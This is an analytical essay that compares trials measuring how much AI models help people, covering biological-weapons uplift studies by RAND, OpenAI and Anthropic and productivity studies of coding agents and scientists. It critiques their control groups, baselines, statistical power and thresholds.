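*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that RAND ran from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on a written plan. Experts rated the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, and the average was 3.52 without a chatbot and 3.30 with one (p = 0.64).

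The exercise could have missed a sizeable effect because the control group had only four teams. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, and 0.8 points would be an improvement of more than a fifth. One chatbot also refused so many questions that its users relied on the internet instead, much like the control group.

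Differences between teams were much larger than any effect of AI. RAND added three more teams, all with a chatbot. Two knew little about biology or AI and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third consisted of experienced chatbot users and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, but its plan skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND announced that chatbots do not raise the risk of a biological attack, and Walsh (2024) later discussed the study's limits. A study of twelve teams using 2023 models cannot support so broad a conclusion.

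OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published the same month, was larger. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written research tasks in sessions of up to five hours, and experts graded the answers out of 10 for accuracy. Scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two gains are hard to compare because the biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version.

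OpenAI acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects, and warned against relying on statistical significance alone. A company can reasonably wait for clear evidence of a gain before buying a coding tool, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to rule out a large increase in risk. For that decision, the top of the confidence interval matters more than whether the interval includes zero.

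### Anthropic's written-plan trials

Few trials of this kind are public. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

Anthropic reported one such trial in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model. Groups of eight to ten novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% for the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Every plan contained at least one mistake serious enough to make the whole plan fail.

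Anthropic expresses uplift as a ratio, the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to be reassuring, and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

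The caution made sense, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's low score. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have put Opus 4 at 2.8, and a 2.5-point difference in the control average could easily come from which eight or ten people were in the group. No model could have reached the upper threshold, an uplift of 5, in this trial, because even a perfect plan would score only four times the control group's 25%.

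In November 2025, Anthropic reported testing Claude Opus 4.5 with a harder written task for biologists with doctorate-level training. The control scores in the table are calculated from the published scores and ratios.

| Model | Time allowed | Control group's score | Score with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.27 | 0.498 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.34 | 0.668 | 1.97 |

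Anthropic had said that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was just below that. It would have been 2.44 against the earlier control group, but that comparison would credit the model with the effect of two extra days of work. The extra time also affects how much Opus 4.5 seems to improve on Opus 4. The raw score rose by 34%, but the ratio rose by only 8%.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorate-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Out of 18 possible critical failures, protocols averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the internet-only group's, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview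 averaged 4.0 failures in five runs without a person, so the trial does not show that the biologists improved on what the model could do alone.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices using models from mid-2025, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten people from non-science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds worked only with AI or only without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that the experts attempted.

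*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each worked alone on five tasks chosen to represent skills that could be misused. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

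Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Both findings suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than a planned comparison because the researchers chose these analyses after learning that few people had finished.

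Most of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 probably comes from the tasks, since the control condition and the models were similar. Zhang's problems included benchmarks on which models already outscored specialists, so a novice could sometimes do well by passing on the model's answer, while a novice in the laboratory still had to do the work by hand. The internet was also a strong baseline in the laboratory, where both of Hong's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Neither trial gave AI to trained biologists, who might make better use of it in a laboratory.

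| Trial | Control condition | People | Task | Time allowed | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Internet only | 12 teams of three researchers | Written plan | 80 hours each | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Internet only | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | 5 hours | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
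| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Internet only | Novices, 8–10 per group | Written plan | 2 days | 2.53 times the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Internet only | Trained biologists | Written protocol | 4 days | 1.97 times the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Internet only, or Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained biologists | Written protocol | 16 hours | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
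| Zhang and colleagues | Internet only | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | Up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Internet only | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 8 weeks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

There is good reason to distrust the written trials. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that developers' tests are weak evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with AI, and that settling the question probably requires physical trials. It still finds Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 largely justified, because the tests leave the danger plausible. RAND has published a more worried view since its 2023 exercise. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users. Such examples show what a model can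 do, but a control group is needed to show how much people could have done without it.

### Keeping chatbots out of the control group

An internet-only control group is hard to maintain when search engines put AI answers above their results. If the control group in a safety trial gets help from AI, the model being tested looks less dangerous than it is.

Hong's team did the most to prevent this. Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by the researchers, who blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on both the devices and the network. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, each in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had benefited as much as the AI group, the measured effect would have shrunk by about a twentieth, and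 leaving them out did not change the conclusions. However, these figures rely on participants having answered the survey honestly.

Zhang's team relied more on trust. It told the control group to use a search setting without AI summaries and logged every use of the AI models on its own platform, but it could not rule out use elsewhere. Most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but they may also have had little reason to try hard without AI.

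Strict blocking also limits who the results apply to. Hong's participants could read forums but not post questions, and they had no email or messaging, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone working without outside help. AI would probably add less for a person who can ask a knowledgeable friend, because that person has a stronger baseline.

### Total uplift and added uplift

By 2026 almost anyone can use a capable chatbot, so a control group without one no longer reflects the resources people ordinarily have. Whether this is a flaw depends on the trial's purpose.

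- total uplift = result with the new model ÷ result with the internet only
- added uplift = result with the new model ÷ result with the internet and existing models

In an invented example, 5 in 100 people complete a difficult task with only the internet, 9 with the models already available, and 10 with a new release. The new release has a total uplift of 2 over the internet alone (10/5) and an added uplift of 1.11 over the existing models (10/9).

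The argument for using added uplift is that a developer controls only its own releases. Withholding the new model would prevent one extra success in 100 attempts, because people would keep using the older models. If some of those are open models that anyone can download, nobody can withdraw them. A developer that used total uplift might hold back a model with large medical benefits to avoid a risk that already exists.

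The first argument for measuring total uplift is that it counts all five extra successes in 100 that AI as a whole has caused. If three companies offer equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, since people could use the other two, yet the three together account for the whole increase. Total uplift also indicates whether a model needs safeguards, even if a similar one already exists. Finally, comparing a new model with existing ones can understate its importance. If the existing models' safeguards block dangerous questions, a control group that uses those models with the safeguards removed gets more help than the public does.

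A similar problem may affect the comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview version had no safeguards but does not say the same of the Opus 4.6 version. If Opus 4.6 refused some questions, part of the gap between 6.6 and 4.3 critical failures is due to refusals rather than ability.

### When the baseline moves with each release

Developers who use added uplift release after release run into the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose a control group with only the internet scores 25%, as in the Opus 4 trial, and each new model raises the score by 30%.

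| Release | Score | Added uplift | Total uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 42.3% | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| Third | 54.9% | 1.3 | 2.20 |
| Fourth | 71.4% | 1.3 | 2.86 |

No release looks much more dangerous than the last, but the fourth passes the lower threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic used. Small trials make such gradual increases harder to detect. With ten people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points, a difference has to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant. The first two increases, of 7.5 and 9.8 points, would usually fall short of that, even though they add up to 17.3 points.

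In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave this "frog-boiling effect" as its reason for not treating one of its biology question sets as strong evidence of safety. Anthropic says its policy is to measure uplift against what people could do with the tools available in 2023. An internet-only group is the nearest substitute, but it is imperfect because websites now contain AI-written text and many participants have spent years learning from chatbots. Both could raise the control group's score and so lower the measured total uplift.

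A fixed baseline also gives less protection if the threshold moves. In November 2025, Anthropic said that fewer than 4.5 critical failures on its written protocol task would be an important signal. Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met that threshold, but by April 2026 Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8, explaining that the task concerned a published method. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the earlier threshold, and by April it already applied strong safeguards against help with known weapons. Still, anyone comparing the two system cards needs both thresholds to see that the result met the earlier one but not the later one.

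Developers have sometimes judged a model's biology risk without running a human trial on it. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in areas such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners without those safeguards. In July, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Claude Opus 5, because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many of those tests. Anthropic ranked it lower partly because of a 24-hour design project, which Mythos 5 completed in its only attempt and Opus 5 failed twice. Those three attempts are thin evidence for a ranking. Mythos 5 is also an odd baseline for judging the risk from public use, since the public could not use it without safeguards, although Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as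 its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic training. The open question is whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. The review calls for larger human trials and independent assessments. To answer that question, a trial's control group would need to be expert teams working with their usual colleagues and tools, rather than novices with only the internet. The trial's designers would also have to decide whether those tools include last year's AI.

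## Social scientists given a coding agent for two months

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, published on 7 December 2026, reports a trial in which 400 researchers got two months of free access to Claude Code. The control group got nothing but could use any AI it liked, whereas researchers in the biology trials tried to keep AI away from the control group. Over six months, the 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post significantly more papers.

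Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran the trial, supplied the accounts and published the results. It registered the outcomes in advance, which limited its freedom to pick flattering ones. A company trying to sell the tool would also be unlikely to choose the trial's result on papers.

### Who took part

Anthropic recruited by email in February and March 2026 and offered accounts on Claude Max, a paid plan that includes Claude Code. The offer probably attracted people who were already curious about AI. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which covers the first survey, counts people as adopters if they used a coding agent from the command line more than once a week, so those who had tried Claude Code a few times or used agents only through a desktop app counted as non-adopters.

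*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. Anthropic separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents. It randomly chose 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of Claude Max, worth about $200, and the remaining 560 formed the control group. Participants received surveys at the start, after three months and after six months. In the final survey, 82% of the Claude Code group and 79% of the control group replied, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the result much.

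Social scientists in the control group could still use any AI available to them in 2026, and AI use was already common. In the first survey, 81% of respondents had used AI in their research. Among AI users without a coding agent, 77% had used AI to write code, usually by asking a chatbot. After the free months ended, 14% of the control group were paying for Claude Max, the product being tested, compared with 31% of the group that had received it free.

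Anthropic found that the share of surveyed social scientists who regularly used a coding agent rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. If the October figure covers all 1,208 people and the earlier adopters kept using their agents, about a quarter of the other 960, across both groups, had become regular users by then.

### A small difference in use

The Claude Code group used AI only a little more than the control group did. The table shows the share of each group that used AI for three steps of research, and the share that paid for Claude Max afterwards. (A robustness check repeats an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result holds.) The last column estimates the effect of use by dividing the 14% gain in projects by the gap between the two groups' shares.

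| Measure of use | Claude Code group | Control group | Gap in points | Implied effect of use on projects started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for data cleaning | 34% | 25% | 9 | 156% |
| AI for analysis | 42% | 35% | 7 | 200% |
| AI for robustness checks | 39% | 28% | 11 | 127% |
| Paid for Claude Max later | 31% | 14% | 17 | 82% |

A coding agent seems unlikely to lead social scientists to start two or three times as many projects. The free account probably also helped people whose answer stayed the same, so the division overstates the effect. For example, a researcher who switched from pasting code from a chatbot to using Claude Code used AI for analysis both before and after. The gap in use of Claude Code itself was also probably wider during the free months. People reported their own output, so part of the 14% may have come from how they answered the surveys. Someone who has just received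 a $200 subscription may be more willing to count a half-formed idea as a project.

The trial does not rule out an increase in papers. The estimate is a 3.5% rise, with a 95% interval from a 6.4% fall to a 14.5% rise, so papers could have increased by as much as projects did. A rough calculation from the width of that interval suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 15%. If the offer changed how only 9% of people worked, they would have needed to produce more than two and a half times as many papers as before for the trial to detect the increase reliably.

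The effect of access is the right figure for a university deciding whether to hand out free trial accounts. It is much less useful for estimating how fast social science would progress if everyone used an agent every day. It also reflects the agents available during the free months, which probably fell mostly in the spring of 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June.

### Researchers who had already adopted

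The 248 earlier adopters did much better than non-adopters. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 5.5 grade papers on six aspects of quality.

| Outcome | Earlier adopters compared with non-adopters | Claude Code group compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 24% more | 14% more |
| Papers | 27% more | 3.5% more (−6.4% to +14.5%) |
| Quality score | 0.28 standard deviations higher | About the same |

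Anthropic attributes the adopters' lead at least partly to selection. In the first survey, 39% of economists used coding agents, compared with 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them, and people with typically male names adopted at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names. When Anthropic compared output in that survey, it adjusted for discipline, career stage and the week people answered, but not for university or for things no survey captures well, such as ambition or a good supply of research assistants.

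The timing also points to selection. Respondents to the first survey reported their output over the previous six months, roughly September 2025 to March 2026, and adopters had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same field and at the same career stage. But discussion of Claude Code among researchers took off only in late December, so many adopters had probably used an agent for two or three months. A working paper posted in January was mostly finished before late December. Some people had adopted earlier, and agents can help to finish a paper, but such a large lead so soon suggests that many adopters were already posting more before they used an agent.

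The adopters used agents every week, while the offer changed the habits of only some of the people who received it, so subtracting one column of the table from the other does not show how much of the adopters' lead in papers comes from selection. Suppose agents raise a weekly user's output of papers by 27%. An offer that raised weekly use by 13 percentage points would then increase papers by 3.5%, the increase Anthropic measured. A 13-point gap in weekly use is quite possible, since the gap in paying for Claude Max was 17 points. The trial is therefore compatible with selection explaining all of the 27% or none of it.

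The two groups may also differ in how much they gain from agents. Early adopters presumably included the people whose work suited agents best. Everyone in the randomised part had held off until March 2026, and some may have had good reasons, such as work that suited agents less well.

The quality scores are the better evidence for selection, since the Claude Code group scored no higher than the control group. If the grader, which Anthropic made, favoured the kind of analysis or prose that Claude produces, that would have raised the Claude Code group's scores too.

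### Counting papers by scientists who use AI

Before this trial, most evidence on AI and scientific output came from studies of publication records. These studies cover millions of papers, but researchers have to infer from the papers who used AI, and how they do so determines who is in the comparison group.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied papers posted on three preprint servers. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped write it, and dated an author's adoption from the first such paper. The baseline was the output of authors whose papers showed no such signs. After adopting, authors posted about a third more papers on the largest server and over half more on the other two.

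Dating an author's adoption of AI from their first AI-flagged paper can create a false productivity gain. Suppose an author posts papers at random times, averaging one every six months, and AI doesn't change that rate. A six-month window that opens with the first flagged paper contains that paper plus, on average, one more, so the author's output appears to double. The count for the months before the window is also too low, because any flagged paper in them would have started the window sooner. Statisticians call this stopping-time selection. Leaving the first flagged paper out of the count removes the first error but not the second.

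*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the finding against this kind of bias, following a critical comment by Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet. Even if the association holds, it doesn't explain why some authors took up AI and others didn't. For example, an author with three half-written papers has more reason to try a chatbot than an author with none.

Hao, Xu and colleagues used a much broader meaning of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They searched natural science papers for research that used AI methods, including machine learning from the decades before chatbots. Scientists who had published such work produced 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than scientists who had not.

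Scientists who write more papers have more chances to be counted as AI users. In an invented example, 5% of all papers use AI, regardless of who writes them, and AI has no effect on output. Half of the scientists write 20 papers each and half write 3. The chance of having at least one paper that uses AI is 64% for those who write 20 and 14% for those who write 3. Scientists counted as users average about 17 papers and the others about 8, so users appear to be twice as productive. Comparing scientists within the same field and career stage reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

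Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They also miss AI use that a paper doesn't mention, which puts some users in the comparison group and makes the measured difference smaller. Demirer and colleagues, in software, matched each adopter to a similar non-adopter. This accounts for differences in past output, but not for whatever led one person to adopt and the other not to.

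### Estimates with no control group

A month before the trial results, Anthropic published much larger numbers. Its *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. Of these, 128,914 were in the Claude chat and Cowork apps and 78,135 were in Claude Code, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists.

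The company used this material to model how much AI could speed up research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that current AI, if scientists adopted it widely, could raise output to 2.02 times its present level in statistics, 1.96 times in computer science and 1.41 times in chemistry. If AI took over every stage except physical work, the model's estimates rise to 15 to 16 times in some computational fields and three to four times in laboratory sciences.

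These figures depend mainly on the share of research hours that AI could take over. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), reports that Anthropic puts that share at between 27% and 52%, with a median of 38%. If scientists spend the hours they save on more research of the same kind, handing 27% of their hours to AI raises output to 1.37 times the baseline (1/0.73). Output reaches 1.61 times the baseline at 38% and 2.08 times at 52%. These outputs roughly match the range of Anthropic's estimates for separate fields. The conversion works less well for the laboratory sciences. Scientists there spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which would cap the gain at 2.5 times, but Anthropic's model gives three to four. The model holds the research budget fixed instead of the number of people, so some of the extra gain may come from spending the money saved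 on more laboratory work.

The baseline in this calculation is the number of hours the same research would take without AI, which nobody measured. All the sessions come from people who were already using Claude, mostly for tasks it does well. Data analysis made up 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, while generating ideas and hypotheses made up 2.1%, although the surveyed scientists ranked ideas as the most important step towards discoveries. Computer scientists accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code research sessions but are 4.3% of the world's scientists. Usage records from other companies have the same limit. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. These figures don't measure how much more the scientists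 produce.

The model's doubling and the trial's 3.5% rise do not strictly contradict each other. The model assumes that scientists hand over to AI every task it can do, while the trial compared two groups whose use of AI differed by about ten percentage points. Only the trial measured what researchers produced, so the larger numbers are better described as forecasts that depend on the model's assumptions.

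### Six months is a short time to write a paper

The trial may also have ended too soon to detect an increase in papers. A social scientist has to collect data, analyse it, write a draft and present it before posting a paper, and few projects started in April get through all of that by October. Most papers that the Claude Code group posted during the trial must therefore have begun before it.

A trial's result then depends on how long it runs and which stage AI speeds up. In the next table, every project normally takes 18 months from start to posted paper, and the researcher keeps the agent throughout. In one case, the agent increases project starts by 14% and has no other effect. In the other, it lets the researcher finish every project two months sooner but doesn't increase starts. Each figure is the gain in papers since the trial began.

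| Length of follow-up | 14% more starts | Every project finished two months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 33% |
| 18 months | 0% | 11% |
| 36 months | 7% | 6% |

A short trial misses the lasting gain in the first case. In the second case it exaggerates a one-off gain, because eight months' worth of papers appear in the first six. The small rise Anthropic measured fits the first case better than the second, though it would also fit if agents do little for papers at either stage. If agents had cut two months from most projects already under way, the trial should have detected it, unless too few people used them for that.

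The extra projects may also never become papers. An agent makes it easy to try an idea, so researchers may start projects that they would once have dropped after a day's thought. Projects can also accumulate at the next stage. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spending a lot of time checking AI output. Chen and Stratton found a similar backlog in code review at software firms.

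*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes how this might happen on a small scale. Twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. All three teams said they couldn't keep up with checking the tools' output, and one stopped using AI to design its experiment. The observers logged 33 uses of AI and recorded no decision to accept, change or reject the output for 27 of them. The pilot had no control group, and the deadline alone could have caused these problems. Researchers with six months have far more time to check the output, but they also have more of it.

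Early adopters show the same pattern as the trial. In the first survey, they had posted more working papers and applied for more grants, but had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic suggests that journal submission may come later, or that agents may help more with starting a project than with perfecting a paper.

A longer follow-up would help to separate these explanations, but its baseline would be weaker. The free accounts lasted only two months, and many of the control group will probably have bought a coding agent by 2028, so the comparison would then measure the effect of a head start. Anthropic could get more from its existing data by following each project started during the trial, in both groups, and recording whether it became a paper, how long that took and whether its author used an agent. If most of the extra projects are abandoned, the 14% overstates the gain, and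 that would become clear well before the last papers came out.

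## Staff surveys and the gap between speed and value

A count of projects or papers gives minor and major ones equal weight. Between February and April 2026, METR instead asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI had made their work. Respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The same people reported producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

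The speed question was about how much longer the tasks people had done with AI would have taken without it. For value, METR asked about work that "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", in three ways:

- If your team had to replace you with equally skilled people who had no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- Without AI, how many months would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's?
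- "What fraction of the value you currently deliver" could you produce if you lost your AI tools?

Answers of "two copies", "two months" and "one half" to the survey's three questions all mean a twofold gain, so the questions should give roughly the same result. However, the question about fractions gave the lowest estimates of the gain, according to the Financial Times newsletter *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* METR had expected the question about copies to give higher estimates than the one about months, because splitting one person's job among several people wastes time, but it found no clear difference.

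METR also asked one of these questions about other dates. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

METR recruited respondents through GitHub, university directories, its own contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, while METR staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. METR paid about 70% of respondents, $200 each on average. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code. People who finish a long survey about AI probably use it more, or have stronger views about it, than those who ignore the email.

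The 1.3 for March 2025 is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when their work was actually taking longer with AI. However, those were different people doing different work.

METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because the answers contradicted one another too often. It considers the rest broadly consistent, although only about a third of respondents gave answers with no warning signs. It also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two others described feats that seemed beyond current agents. A fifth probably did have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, though METR doubted that its value had risen as much. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

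METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that their estimates are closer to the truth because they know how badly developers misjudged their own productivity in the first trial. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of a large gain. Employers receive most of the value of their staff's work, so the amount an employee would give up to keep AI could be far from what the tools are worth. METR also used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the salaries.

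One of the two Financial Times writers answered the questions about their own job and estimated that the previous month's work would have taken about a week longer without AI, a gain of roughly 25%. But only three of the five extra working days would have gone on tasks critical to the quality of the work, and readers might not have missed the rest. Counting only those three days, the gain is about 15%.

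### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR published an analysis of why gains in speed and gains in value differ. It starts with an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and making four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight code changes a day.

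The gain on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the original day's work, and the gain on new tasks is how much faster it makes the work the engineer does now. To calculate the gain in value, METR treats the value of output as the square root of the product of documents and code changes. Doubling both therefore doubles the value, but doubling only one raises it by 41%.

- gain on old tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) = 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or 33%
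- gain on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 8 × ½) = 12 ÷ 8 = 1.50, or 50%
- gain in value = √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) = 5.66 ÷ 4 = 1.41, or 41%

The three figures differ more as the speedup grows. In METR's more extreme case, a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day before AI, and four of each with it.

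- gain on old tasks = 8 ÷ (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.67, or 67%
- gain on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) ÷ 8 = 24 ÷ 8 = 3, or 200%
- gain in value = √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) = 4 ÷ 1.79 = 2.24, or 124%

In this case, an engineer who reports being "3 times as fast" is right about today's work, but that work is worth only 2.24 times as much as the work they used to do. The survey's medians show a similar gap, with 3 times for speed and up to 2 times for value. The similarity may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how respondents' work divides up or what it is worth.

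These formulas assume this value rule and a day split evenly between the two kinds of work. If AI makes code changes *s* times as fast, the gain is 2*s* ÷ (*s* + 1) on old tasks, (*s* + 1) ÷ 2 on new tasks, and √*s* in value.

| Speedup on code changes | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 20 times | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.50 |

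The gain on old tasks stays below 2 times because the four hours of documents remain, but the gain on new tasks has no limit. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the gain on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, although the academic could have done without the website. METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value in its survey wasn't larger.

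### Why value usually falls in between

In the first example, AI lets the engineer finish what used to be a day's work in six hours. The engineer could use the other two hours to do a third more of everything, which would make the day worth a third more. If they choose a different mix, it is presumably because that mix is worth at least as much. The gain in value is therefore at least 33%.

Before AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, or 2.67 documents and 5.33 code changes. They chose to produce four of each instead, which must have been worth at least as much. The new day's work is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old day's.

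Statisticians who measure the cost of living face the same problem, with money in place of hours and prices in place of the time each task takes. The engineer's old basket of tasks used to take eight hours and now takes six, a fall of 25%. The new basket would have taken twelve hours and now takes eight, a fall of 33%. The time needed to produce the same value falls by 29%, between the two, because the engineer does more of the tasks that have become quicker, as shoppers buy more of what has become cheaper. METR traces this reasoning to the economist Konüs's work in 1924.

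The argument depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing the most valuable mix. METR warns that the order could reverse if they don't. The next table uses the earlier example of the engineer who became twice as fast at making code changes, and adds two invented mistakes.

| How the engineer spends the day with AI | Old tasks | New tasks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mix: 4 documents, 8 code changes | +33% | +50% | +41% |
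| Enjoys using agents: 1 document, 14 code changes | +33% | +88% | −6% |
| Thinks AI helps with documents: 6 documents, 4 code changes | +33% | +25% | +22% |

In the second row, the engineer honestly reports the largest speedup in the table while producing less value than before. Someone might also use an agent on a job that it slows down today because they expect to learn from it, which makes today's gain in value look too small. METR adds that there is no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks, and the two task-based gains depend on how the researcher divides it.

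### An estimate for the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, estimated a productivity gain for the whole US economy from individual tasks. They sampled 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. On average, Claude estimated that tasks would take about 90 minutes without AI and about 80% less time with it. The estimated saving ranged from 56% for hardware problems to 90% for healthcare assistance.

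METR reconstructs the rest of the calculation:

1. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation.
2. People regularly used Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages.
3. Taking 80% less time means working 5 times as fast.
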